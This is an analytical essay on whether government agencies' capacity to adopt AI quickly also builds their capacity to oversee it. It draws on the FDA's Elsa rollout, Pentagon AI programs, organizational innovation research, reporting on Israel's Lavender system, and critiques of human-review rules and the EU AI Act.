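# Does the Capacity to Adopt AI Quickly Bring the Capacity to Oversee It?

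## The question, and who adopts and who oversees

Governments use artificial intelligence to draft reports, process benefit claims, identify objects in satellite images and choose which sites to inspect. Some public organizations adopt such tools within weeks, others much more slowly. The ability to adopt a tool is different from the ability to oversee it, which means finding out how well it performs and correcting or stopping it when it performs badly. People disagree about whether the first ability produces the second, and the answer affects how governments should spend money on AI and whom they should put in charge of it.

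The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and medical devices for sale, faced both parts of the question, adoption and oversight, in the summer of 2025. The agency announced on May 8 that it would extend AI to all its centers, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery in *FDA teases faster approval times with new agency-wide AI tool*. On June 2, 25 days later, it launched Elsa, a large language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to generate text of its own) for reading, writing and summarizing. The FDA's launch statement mentioned an earlier pilot with scientific reviewers, so the work took longer than 25 days. Still, the launch came four weeks before the June 30 deadline that Marty Makary, then the commissioner, had set. The agency said staff were already using Elsa to speed up reviews of clinical trial protocols and to identify inspection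 targets.

The agency gave no figure in that statement for how often Elsa's answers were wrong. It also had not explained in any detail how it would evaluate them, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality*. Two days after the launch, *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) quoted some employees who found the tool accurate and helpful and others who had received wrong answers. The next month, three employees told CNN that Elsa had made up studies or misrepresented real ones. When CNN asked Makary about this, he said, "I have not heard those specific concerns," and pointed out that staff used Elsa voluntarily, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. Jeremy Walsh, the agency's head of AI, acknowledged the problem, but only by comparing Elsa to other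 large language models, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*.

Neither reply included an error rate, which is a little odd for an agency that routinely demands such numbers from drug makers. The accounts of three unhappy employees don't establish one either, so nobody outside the agency could tell whether Elsa was right 99 times in 100 or far less often.

The tool has since moved closer to the center of the agency's work. Athni, writing for the medical publisher JMIR, describes a version 4.0 that FDA staff use inside the agency's main data platform, and argues that the gains depend on people verifying what it produces. Makary and Walsh have both left. As of July 2026 it was unclear who led or governed AI across the agency, a regulatory strategy executive told Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*

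### Buying, deploying and using

Adoption capacity is an organization's ability to acquire a new technology, reorganize around it and use it at scale. Adopting AI therefore takes several steps, though people often speak of it as one event. An agency can sign a contract for a system that nobody uses, or give all its staff access and find that they use it only for trivial tasks.

Buying here means signing a contract or deciding to build in-house. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) examined the AI uses that US federal agencies list publicly and found that contractors were involved in developing 72 percent of the fully deployed systems whose developer was reported. This matters for oversight because the seller may know things about the product's performance that the buyer does not.

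Deploying a system means putting it where staff can reach it. The US Defense Department did this for its whole workforce with GenAI.mil, a site that first offered Google's Gemini for Government, a chatbot. In its launch statement, the Department of War (the department's other name, explained below) reported that the tools had security certification for sensitive unclassified information. It also asserted that checking answers against Google Search made them reliable. A security approval, such as the "authority to operate" that a US government system needs before it can run on an official network, covers whether the data are safe but not whether the answers are good.

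Use at scale comes later and requires the reorganizing that the definition mentions, which includes training, new routines, and someone deciding which tasks are suitable. The department promised free training to all employees, but sources told DefenseScoop, a trade news site, that GenAI.mil had gone live without comprehensive guides or formal training, beyond a ban on uploading personal data. TechRadar's *‘Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can’* reports that workers were unsure how to use AI and that senior officials publicly urged them to use the platform anyway.

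Even an exact count of users would not show how much depends on the answers they get. Makary told CNN that most FDA staff used Elsa for its "organization abilities," such as finding studies and summarizing meetings. NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* contrasts this remark with his earlier claims that Elsa would revolutionize drug approval. A mistake in a meeting summary matters less than one in a drug's safety profile, which could hurt someone. Counts of AI uses have a similar weakness, because a pilot and a system that thousands depend on are each listed as one use. Bilodeau notes that the FDA's own list grew by 148 percent between 2024 and 2025. Brookings found that, across the government, nearly 60 percent of listed uses with a known status were still pilots or had not reached deployment.

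### Three levels of oversight

Oversight capacity is an organization's ability to learn how its AI systems perform, to correct or stop them, and to answer for the results. Different people do these things, and some work more closely with the systems than others.

The closest overseer is the person who reviews an output before acting on it. Joint Base San Antonio reported that GenAI.mil shows users a reminder to double-check everything it provides. One FDA employee told CNN that you can't rely on anything you don't have time to check. Review is meaningful only if the reviewer has the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome. Even a very good reviewer sees only one output at a time, so she can catch an invented study but can't tell how many others came before it that month.

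To know that, an agency needs an office that tests and monitors the system as a whole. CNN's question to the FDA was essentially a question for such an office. The office draws a random sample of outputs, has qualified people compare each with the source documents, and counts the mistakes. If they check 300 summaries and find no error, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 percent, since a system that erred 1 percent of the time would pass 300 checks without an error only about one time in twenty. The office repeats the test when the vendor changes the model or when staff begin using the system for something new. It also needs the power to restrict or withdraw the system so that it can act on what it finds.

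Auditors, courts and legislatures outside the agency can also demand answers. Congress can compel a commissioner to produce a number, whereas a news network can only embarrass him. The number of reports Congress requires from the Defense Department, on all subjects, rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to federal audit figures that Fortune (2026) cites. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, has described loading the papers for one annual report into an AI tool, which drafted in five hours what would have taken staff 200 hours. This is not improper if somebody checks the draft, but what Congress learns can then depend on how carefully one reviewer checks it.

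Outside bodies face two further difficulties. The first is technical. When an ordinary database query gives a strange result, an administrator can trace the logic step by step. Brookings points out that when an AI system recommends denying someone a benefit, the reasoning may be hard to explain or even reproduce, which complicates an audit. The second difficulty is knowing whom to ask. In November 2026, Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm to a reporter who was running the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI software for command and intelligence. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) found that the office responsible for the system had by then cut its public leadership page to two names.

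### The American bodies that recur

Most of the public evidence on the question is American, and much of it concerns the military. A few organizations come up repeatedly.

The Defense Department is the largest of them. Since a presidential order in September 2025, it has also called itself the Department of War, which the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes as a secondary title. Formally changing the name would take an act of Congress.

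Inside the department, the Chief Digital and AI Office leads both the adoption of AI and the policy for overseeing it. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit of October 2026, the office writes guidance on Responsible AI, the department's approach to making systems safe and trustworthy, and the military services and defense agencies carry out that guidance. Until August 2025 the office reported directly to the deputy secretary, the department's second-ranking official. It now sits under the official in charge of research and engineering. On November 13, 2026, the department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office, as Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports, but nearly everything written about the office uses the older name. The change follows an order that federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" where they used to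 write "Artificial Intelligence" (FDA, 2026). The order marks no technical milestone, and Vincent notes that it leaves existing AI regulations as they were.

The department's operational test office, under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, examines whether new systems work and are safe in realistic conditions. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told DefenseScoop that the department had recently halved the office's size.

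The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, sets the rules for civil agencies. Its memoranda require agencies to appoint chief AI officers and publish an inventory of their AI use cases each year. OMB also defines "high-impact" AI as AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions affecting people's rights or safety. Agencies using it must meet minimum safeguards and report on testing, impact assessment, monitoring and appeals. The Defense Department is exempt from the inventory, as GAO noted in a review of generative AI. Knowledge of military AI therefore comes mainly from auditors and reporters.

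The auditor is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. It has published a framework of practices for holding agencies accountable for AI, from design to continuous monitoring after deployment. GAO can examine and recommend but cannot give orders. In the October 2026 audit, it suggested that Congress consider directing the Defense Department to carry out recommendations GAO had already made.

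### What the answer could be, and what would show it

The capacity to adopt AI quickly and the capacity to oversee it may be what economists call complements, meaning that more of one makes the other easier. Skilled staff are the obvious link, since an agency needs much the same in-house expertise to build a system as to supervise a vendor's. If this view is right, quick adopters should also test more, publish fuller accounts of their safeguards and fix faults sooner. Stronger evidence would be that an agency gets better at oversight as it becomes faster, without anyone having set out to improve oversight.

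In its 2022 plan for Responsible AI, the Defense Department argued, according to GAO's summary, that trustworthy systems overcome hesitancy and so speed adoption. This is a claim that oversight helps adoption, and it could be true even if fast adoption did nothing for oversight.

The speed of adoption and the quality of oversight may also be unrelated. Fast and slow adopters would then include about the same proportion of agencies that check their AI systems carefully, and good oversight would have some other cause, such as a statute or a dedicated budget.

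The remaining possibility is that the two capacities compete, so that more of one makes the other harder. Economists would call them substitutes. Khlaaf complained to DefenseScoop that proper evaluation and risk assessment usually take significantly longer than four Pentagon contracts for advanced AI models had allowed. If the two do compete, fast adopters should have shorter trials, less thorough testing and fewer people with the power to say no, and each new push for speed should weaken oversight. The effect should be worst where adoption and oversight need the same staff or the same weeks.

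Concentrated authority, quick purchasing and tolerance for risk may each affect oversight differently, so there may be no single answer for adoption capacity as a whole. An agency that can buy quickly might also be able to drop a bad product quickly, while a willingness to act before the dangers are known might not help with oversight at all.

The evidence can also mislead. Large agencies tend to have more AI systems and more auditors, so the two could rise together across agencies even if fast adoption contributed nothing to oversight. An agency may publish a safeguard and not apply it. Records of failure are especially hard to interpret, because an agency that searches thoroughly for errors will find more of them. For these reasons, comparing one agency before and after it speeds up adoption usually gives better evidence than comparing two agencies.

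Governments are already acting as if they knew the answer. The Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026 puts speed first, and OMB's memoranda encourage civil agencies to move faster as well. If the capacity to adopt AI quickly brings the capacity to oversee it, better oversight will follow from faster adoption. If the two are unrelated, governments have to build oversight separately, with its own staff, money and authority, but they need not slow adoption to do it. If the two compete, overseers will also need protection from those pushing for faster adoption, which probably means that they should not work for them. Wrongly counting on adoption to bring oversight is a worse mistake than building separate oversight that turns out to be unnecessary. The first may leave a government using AI in drug review and military intelligence with no one who can say how often it is wrong, while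 the second wastes some money and some months.

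## What makes an organization quick to adopt AI

Researchers were studying why some organizations adopt new technology faster than others long before AI chatbots were available. Their findings matter here because adoption can help oversight only through the things that make adoption fast. An agency that adopts AI quickly because it employs good engineers could also have them test its systems, but one that is quick because it stopped asking its lawyers for approval has gained nothing that helps with oversight.

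### Cost and disruption

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, developed adoption capacity theory to explain how military innovations spread. In his account, an innovation spreads quickly when it costs little and requires little change from the organizations adopting it. The cost depends on the price of the hardware and on whether the technology has commercial uses, since civilian demand usually spreads a technology faster. The amount of change required depends on how far the innovation disrupts what an organization sees as its main job, and on whether it threatens the people with the highest status, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

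*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) uses the aircraft carrier as its main example. The British navy invented the carrier in 1918, but it was also the best in the world at using battleships, and it saw carriers mainly as a way to launch planes that would spot targets for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and realized that a carrier could be a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union later spent decades trying to master carrier warfare and failed. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding similarly argues that a country's economy gains more from spreading a general-purpose technology widely than from inventing it first.

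Training an advanced AI system takes a lot of computing power, but the finished system is software, which is much cheaper to run and easier to spread. Once a vendor has paid for the training, the differences between fast and slow adopters should therefore be mostly organizational. Horowitz compares two American military projects. Project Maven, which used software to analyze drone video, was relatively easy to adopt because it didn't threaten any high-status job. The X-47B, a drone that could take off and land on carriers autonomously, could have been much more disruptive, and the military failed to fund it.

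Horowitz built the theory for major military innovations and says that it needs adapting before it applies to AI. It does fit GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot site, because the vendor had already built the product and nobody's job had to change before staff could open it. But an organization may adopt a tool quickly either because it is good at reorganizing itself or because the tool required no reorganizing. Horowitz expected that militaries would need trained people to check the quality and reliability of their AI, and an agency can switch on a chatbot without hiring any. The uses that spread fastest may be the ones for which an organization has made the fewest changes, including changes an overseer would want.

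### What the organization already knows

Some organizations find a given change easier than others do, partly because of what their staff already know. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, defined the term as a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially, and argued that this ability depends largely on prior related knowledge. In one experiment they describe, students who already knew Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students for whom LISP was their first programming language. Similarly, firms that do their own research are better at using other people's, so they gain some absorptive capacity as a by-product of that research.

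Because this kind of knowledge builds on itself, a firm that invests too little early on may find it very hard to catch up. Hiring one expert to follow outside developments and explain them to colleagues (a "gatekeeper") helps only if the colleagues know enough to understand. Cohen and Levinthal add that a single gatekeeper can fail when technology is changing quickly and nobody is sure which part of the organization a new idea belongs in. In those conditions, which fit AI fairly well, they recommend exposing a broad range of people to outside ideas.

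Absorptive capacity is a good reason to expect adoption and oversight to go together. Someone who can recognize a valuable product can presumably recognize a worthless one. An analyst who has built a system for sorting documents will know to ask a vendor which documents its product was tested on and how many it got wrong. But Cohen and Levinthal were writing about firms trying to innovate, and judging a product before buying it is different from measuring its mistakes a year later. An agency can also rely on its contractor's knowledge to get a system running and acquire very little of its own.

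### Which traits go with innovation

In 1991 the management scholar Fariborz Damanpour combined the results of 23 earlier studies in a meta-analysis of organizational innovation. He examined 13 possible determinants and found statistically significant associations for ten. Nine were positive:

- specialization, meaning a wide range of specialists
- functional differentiation, or the number of distinct departments
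- professionalism
- technical knowledge
- managers' openness to change
- administrative intensity, or the proportion of managers
- slack, meaning resources beyond what current work requires
- communication with outsiders
- communication within the organization

Centralization was the only factor with a significant negative association. Formalization (reliance on written rules and procedures), the number of layers in the hierarchy, and managers' tenure had no significant association.

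Specialists and technical knowledge help in obvious ways. *Deterring Drunk Driving*, a study of why some US states adopt more drunk-driving laws than others, explains that slack helps because an organization with spare resources can afford to innovate, absorb failures and pay to implement changes. Centralization probably hurts because fewer people are free to propose or try anything. A 2004 review on health services, summarized in *Nursing innovation*, likewise lists decentralization, size and resources among the structural features behind innovativeness.

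Research repeatedly links organizational size to innovation. *A Meta-analysis of Innovation and Organizational Size* pooled 53 studies with conflicting results and found a positive correlation overall. Large organizations tend to have more specialists and more spare resources, which may partly explain the correlation. *Does Innovation Mediate Firm Performance?*, which drew on 83 studies, attributed most of the variation it could explain to organizational capabilities and structure.

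These findings are correlations, and this kind of research generally measures how innovative an organization is by how many innovations it adopts. An organization that adopts ten bad ideas can therefore count as more innovative than one that adopts two good ones and rejects the rest. The ability to reject ideas is a large part of oversight, but it can look like a weakness in such data.

### Starting an innovation and carrying it through

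Damanpour's result for centralization is a problem for governments that concentrate authority to move faster. It might be resolved by an older idea from organization theorists, who thought that loose structures help an organization start an innovation because people have room to experiment, while tighter structures help it carry the innovation through because someone can settle disputes and tell everyone to use the new method.

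Zmud (1981), in *Diffusion of Modern Software Practices*, tested this on 49 software development groups. He asked about six practices and three stages: initiation, adoption and implementation. Three of the practices were technical and changed how analysts and programmers worked, and he expected those people to dislike them. The other three were administrative and gave managers more control over software projects, and he expected the managers to welcome them. He controlled for the groups' size, professionalism and industry.

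Zmud predicted that centralization would be associated with more innovation at every stage, for both kinds of practice. He predicted the same for formalization, except that written rules would hinder the initiation of technical practices and then help with their adoption and implementation. All the associations were small but in the direction he predicted, and most were statistically significant or close to it.

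The loose-then-tight pattern appeared only for formalization, and only for the technical practices. Centralization helped from the start. Zmud suggested that programmers may see a new technical practice as a threat or an inconvenience, and that a centralized and formal process may then be the most effective way to introduce it. *Diffusion of Modern Software Practices*, the 1982 journal version, shows that the groups' managers filled out the questionnaire that supplied the data. They may have seen their own authority as more useful than their programmers did.

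The two findings on centralization can both be right. Damanpour pooled many kinds of organizations and innovations, while Zmud studied software groups whose staff were expected to resist half of the new practices. A later paper by Damanpour, *Organizational Complexity and Innovation*, similarly found that the link between structural complexity and innovation varied with seven factors, including how uncertain the environment was and whether a study focused on implementation. Centralization seems most likely to speed up adoption when leaders want an innovation that their staff don't.

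*Institutional Roadblocks to the Defense Department's Adoption of AI* (2020), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes persistent resistance to disruptive change at the Pentagon. It cites research by RAND, another think tank, which found that people feared losing their value to the organization and did not trust the technology. CNAS recommended pushing AI adoption from the top. This may well work, but staff can resist a tool because it is inconvenient or because it gives wrong answers, and an order from above overrides both objections.

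### What studies of AI adoption add

Most of this research is decades old and concerns other technologies. For *Exploring artificial intelligence adoption in public organizations* (2024), however, Neumann, Guirguis and Steiner interviewed 17 people involved in AI projects at eight Swiss public organizations, from a small municipality to two state-owned enterprises with tens of thousands of employees. They conducted the interviews between August 2020 and July 2021, sorted the organizations by their experience with AI, and rated the importance of about 20 factors at each level of experience.

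Four organizations were beginners, with one AI project each. A suitable project structure, outside partners and motivated staff mattered most to them. Many more factors were important to the two organizations with intermediate experience: support from top management, help for staff in coping with change, fit with the organization's strategy, budget, employees and partners. The two most experienced were the state-owned enterprises, with roughly 50 and 100 AI projects. They still needed top management and partners, but money and staff had become less of a concern, possibly because they had dealt with both earlier. A newer problem for them was friction between the units that built AI tools and the units expected to use them.

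Much of this matches the older work. Partners supplied knowledge that the beginners lacked, as Cohen and Levinthal would expect. Existing business processes mattered little at every level, and some projects deliberately avoided interfering with them. This fits Horowitz's view that the least disruptive uses come first. Written procedure hindered a new technical practice, as Zmud predicted. One federal project leader said officials had rejected the team's trial-and-error approach and insisted on traditional project management.

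Two of the study's beginners, a regional agency and a municipality, had chatbots in regular use even though the projects had not achieved their goals. Neumann and colleagues count these chatbots as successfully implemented, which is reasonable in a study of adoption, but it means that an adopted system may not perform as intended. They were also surprised that no respondent brought up ethics in the unstructured parts of the interviews. The study covers eight organizations, all of which already had an AI project, and project members assessed their own work, so it can suggest which factors matter but can't establish how much. Getting a system into regular use is still hard. Pechtor (2026), in *An Iterative Framework for AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, studied a Swiss chatbot for verifying healthcare costs and describes the step from prototype to sustained use as a significant challenge.

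American agencies report similar obstacles on a larger scale. Brookings interviewed federal technologists and identified talent shortages, a risk-averse culture, and difficulties with procurement and funding. It also cited public distrust of AI.

Talent is the best documented of these factors. Since 2016 the federal government has advertised more than 56,000 technical jobs, and just under 3 percent of the listings mentioned AI skills. The share had reached about 8 percent by 2024, but hiring then fell. The staff cuts of early 2025 may also have removed some of the newest recruits, because they were the easiest to dismiss. Culture is harder to measure, but several technologists who had successfully expanded a pilot said it was important that a supervisor had explicitly given them room to experiment. As for funding, agencies start preparing a budget a year and a half before the fiscal year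 begins, so they have to guess what AI will be able to do by then.

An organization's size also matters. Large agencies listed an average of 211 AI uses in 2025, while small ones listed an average of five. Some of that gap reflects different missions, but Brookings suggests that large agencies may also have more capacity to experiment.

Most of the procurement obstacles are rules, and each rule has a purpose. For example, a system with an authority to operate typically needs a new security assessment after any major change. This requirement suits software that changes once a year better than a model whose vendor updates it every few weeks. Brookings recommends reviewing such rules to see which still make sense.

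### Data and judgment

Even an agency with talented staff and flexible rules may not get good results from AI. Jon Lindsay, a scholar of technology and war, argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that AI depends on the institutions around it. In his account, current AI automates prediction, which means filling in missing information, such as the label for an image or the next word in a text. People still have to supply good data and decide what to do with the prediction. A forecasting system can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet. As prediction becomes easier, data and judgment become more valuable.

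Companies have solved these problems best where they can collect large amounts of representative data and define the task narrowly, most notably in online advertising. Lindsay thinks war is nearly the opposite, because it is rare, each war differs from the last, enemies try to deceive each other, and people on the same side disagree about what they want. He expects militaries that adopt AI to need more formal procedures to make it work, and thinks the result could be too complex to manage.

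His argument suggests that the conditions for adopting AI well overlap with those for overseeing it. An agency needs reliable records of what happened to train or adapt a system and to find out how often it is wrong. Both tasks are difficult where such records don't exist, as in much of combat. But a military can still buy and field a system without them, so fast adoption doesn't show that the records exist.

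Lindsay also recalls the computer scientist David Parnas's complaint about the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for an automated missile shield. Parnas said the organization running the program was so involved in promoting it that it "cannot judge the quality of the research involved." That organization presumably had plenty of technical staff, so Parnas was describing a failure of incentives more than of knowledge.

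### Which of these an overseer could use

Some factors that make an organization quick to adopt AI are resources that oversight also requires. Others only remove delays, without giving the organization anything new to use for oversight. A few help with oversight only if the organization uses them in certain ways.

| What speeds adoption | Type | What an overseer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Shared input | Test systems and question vendors |
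| Good data and records | Shared input | Compare outputs with what actually happened |
| Slack | Shared input | Pay for trials, and keep an older process available as a fallback |
| Support from top management | Depends | Enforce a decision to stop a system, if leaders support that too |
| Outside partners | Depends | Learn from them, if the contract gives access to their test results |
| Waivers of required reviews | Removed delay | Nothing, and the review might have found a fault |
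| Fewer sign-offs | Removed delay | Nothing, and fewer people can refuse |

Resources that are useful for both adopting and overseeing AI don't automatically go to oversight. Data and knowledge are not used up, so an agency that collects good records to build a system can use them again to check it. But staff time and money can be used only once. An engineer who spends the week connecting a new tool to the agency's files can't spend that week testing the previous one. An agency under pressure to adopt quickly may therefore have excellent engineers and still do very little testing.

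Removing a delay can also help oversight when the delay is just time spent in a queue. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which limits how much information federal agencies demand from the public, getting approval for some surveys takes six to nine months. Brookings notes that this makes it harder to improve AI systems using feedback from their users. A faster process would help an agency adopt AI and find out from the public where a system was failing.

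Two agencies could each cut the time between contract and regular use of an AI system from twelve months to four, one by hiring engineers and cleaning up its records, the other by waiving its reviews and dropping half its sign-offs. They would score the same on any measure of adoption speed, but only the first would have gained engineers and records it could use to find out whether the system works.

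## What an organization needs in order to oversee AI

Even an agency with good engineers and well-kept records has to put someone in charge of checking its AI systems and give that person the means to do the job. Many governments rely on a simpler rule that a human must approve each important decision. An official can satisfy that rule by approving every case without reading the files.

Meaningful human oversight is hard to achieve. It requires reviewers who have the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome. The organization also needs the people judging a system to be independent of those who want it used, and to leave a record that someone else can check later. An auditor could ask for evidence of each of these conditions.

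| Condition | What an auditor could ask to see |
|---|---|
| Information about errors | A measured error rate for this task, and the kinds of cases in which the system fails |
| Competence | How many errors the reviewers caught in a test with known errors |
| Time | The number of decisions each reviewer makes in a day |
| Authority | How often reviewers overrule the system, and who can switch it off |
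| Independence | Who employs the testers and sets their budget |
| A record | What the system recommended, what the reviewer did, and what turned out to be true |

An agency can know whether its reviewers are able to do the job only if it tests them, for example by planting 50 errors among real outputs and counting how many they catch. Its claim that they are well trained is not enough evidence.

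### Approval without the means to check

Officials often go on approving decisions when one of these conditions is missing. For example, London police using live facial recognition judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were (Green, 2021, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*). An officer who thinks that six matches in ten are right, when only two are, will stop many innocent people while believing that he is checking the matches.

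Reviewers can have all the authority they need and still lack competence. American judges are free to depart from the computer-generated risk scores that courts use to decide whom to release before trial. Green cites evidence that judges frequently override recommendations to release, and that they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. How many people a court should detain depends partly on how much risk it should accept, but the racial gap is hard to defend on any view. An agency would be wrong to count these overrides as proof of careful review.

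In Detroit, the people who checked a facial recognition system's output lacked authority over the system itself. Police there arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong, the first known American case of its kind. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The detective should have thrown out the match, but the department's leaders had chosen to use a system that, by the chief's own admission, was wrong 96 percent of the time.

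*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the US Defense Department relies on benchmarks supplied by the vendors of its AI models. The department's operational test office could in theory provide an independent assessment, but it has dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list since May 2025, when Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it seven days to cut about half its staff. An official who approves a model under these conditions may be honest, but much of her evidence comes from the company selling it.

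The department is also short of records. The latest public test results for Maven, its main targeting software, date from 2024, when the system identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven may be much better by now. But Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody inside or outside the program can say how many of its identifications were correct during the 2026 campaign against Iran, although commanders approved the strikes. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) points out that a digital system isn't guaranteed to produce the records that accountability requires, or to protect them from later alteration. An agency has to ask for those records when it buys or builds the system.

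### Lavender and the time a review takes

Time is the easiest condition to quantify. The best-known numbers come from journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation of an Israeli military system called Lavender, which +972 Magazine published in April 2024. According to Fortune's summary (2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they matched. People with high scores became potential targets for assassination, and at one point the list reportedly held as many as 37,000 names. The investigation's sources said Israeli intelligence knew the system was only 90 percent accurate at identifying militants. Fortune could not verify their accounts because the investigation did not name them.

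According to the passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted, the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the underlying intelligence. One source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and usually spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

Reviewing 37,000 names once takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or about 6,170 hours at ten minutes each. Fifty reviewers working ten-hour days could finish the faster review in a morning and the slower one in a little over twelve days. Ten minutes is an arbitrary figure and may be far too little for a decision to kill someone. Still, twelve days of work for fifty people is not much for a large army, so a shortage of time on this scale would largely result from how many reviewers the army chose to assign.

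A reviewer needs access to the intelligence and permission to reject a name, as well as time. If the 10 percent error rate applied evenly to the list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. Checking that a target is male can catch only the women among them. Fortune reports that the data behind the system included some civil defense workers, and a male civil defense worker would pass the check whether it lasted 20 seconds or an hour.

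The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes much of this. It told the Guardian that it directs strikes only at military targets and follows the rules of proportionality and precaution. The Conversation reports that it denied using an AI system to identify militants. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the IDF's description of Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. This does not settle how long anyone spent on each name, since officers could read a name from a database as quickly as from any other list. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the military gives them access to its systems.

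Later reporting has also cast doubt on the 20-second figure. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a December 2024 Washington Post investigation and conclude that early accounts of operators having only seconds to decide on a strike were probably incorrect. In their view, the military's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had decided to accept. Kane and Chaudhry, writing a few months later, still repeat the 20-second figure, but mention that the military disputes aspects of the reporting.

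If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important decision was how certain the army had to be before it attacked, and somebody made that decision before anyone reviewed individual targets. Even a careful reviewer will approve many wrong targets if the standard is lax. An overseer would therefore need to know who set the standard and what that person knew about the system's errors.

Ten reviewers at an agency, each working an eight-hour day, have 4,800 minutes between them. If they handle 480 cases a day, each case gets ten minutes. If a new AI tool raises the number to 4,800 and the agency hires nobody, each case gets one minute. Faster adoption therefore reduces the time to review each case unless the agency also adds reviewers or has them check only some of the cases.

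### Green's argument against relying on the reviewer

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, doubts that it would be enough for an agency to give its reviewers whatever they lack. He is writing about oversight in which a person evaluates an algorithm's output when it appears, as a judge does with a risk score. He argues that people cannot do what the rules for this oversight require, and that the rules make bad systems look acceptable.

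Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the EU's data protection law does. An agency can get around this by adding a person who approves everything, so the restriction may encourage rubber-stamping. Another 14 emphasize that officials keep their discretion. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None defines it precisely, but they broadly agree that reviewers must be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information instead of depending on its output. The elements Green lists do not include how long a review should take.

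Green then compares these expectations with research on how people use algorithms. People tend to follow some of an algorithm's bad advice and reject some of its good advice. Explaining the algorithm's output is a popular remedy, but it can make people trust the output more even when it is wrong. Showing people how a model works can make them worse at detecting its errors. Training reduces automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, but doesn't eliminate it. Green also draws on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that organizations usually automate a task because the machine does it better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to notice when the machine is wrong.

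Green's other objection concerns what happens when everyone assumes the reviewer will catch the mistakes. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years, when deciding sentences. The court had doubts about the program and required warnings to accompany its scores. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. If a score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it may, the court should have asked whether it was good enough.

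Austria's public employment service took a similar position on an algorithm that helps decide what assistance job seekers receive. It praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but when the public raised concerns, it described the output as only a "second opinion" for a human to review. An agency that argues this way can take credit for the algorithm when things go well and blame its caseworkers when they don't.

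Before an agency adopts an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, Green would require it to justify the use in writing and show by experiment that its staff can oversee the algorithm and make better decisions with it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the use. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use without the city council's permission. Under Green's proposal, agencies would keep human reviewers wherever the evidence showed that they helped.

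### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Green was writing about the AI Act that the European Commission proposed in 2021. In the version that the EU adopted in 2024, Article 14 requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who receives public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the weakness that worries Green most.

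The article covers information and authority fairly well. Other parts of the Act require automatic logs and require organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border authorities.

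Article 14 sets no minimum time for a review and does not require anyone to test whether overseers catch errors. Overseers can be aware of automation bias and still give in to it. Even if a provider supplies a clear manual, a warning and a stop button, an agency could give each trained reviewer 2,000 cases a day. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, so it would not cover Lavender or Maven.

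### How far the replies go

Green concedes that better design might help. Making people write down their own answer before they see the algorithm's can improve the decisions they make with its help. An evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff overrode many of its errors. Green calls it an open question how much improvement is possible, but he doubts that training and design could remove the problem.

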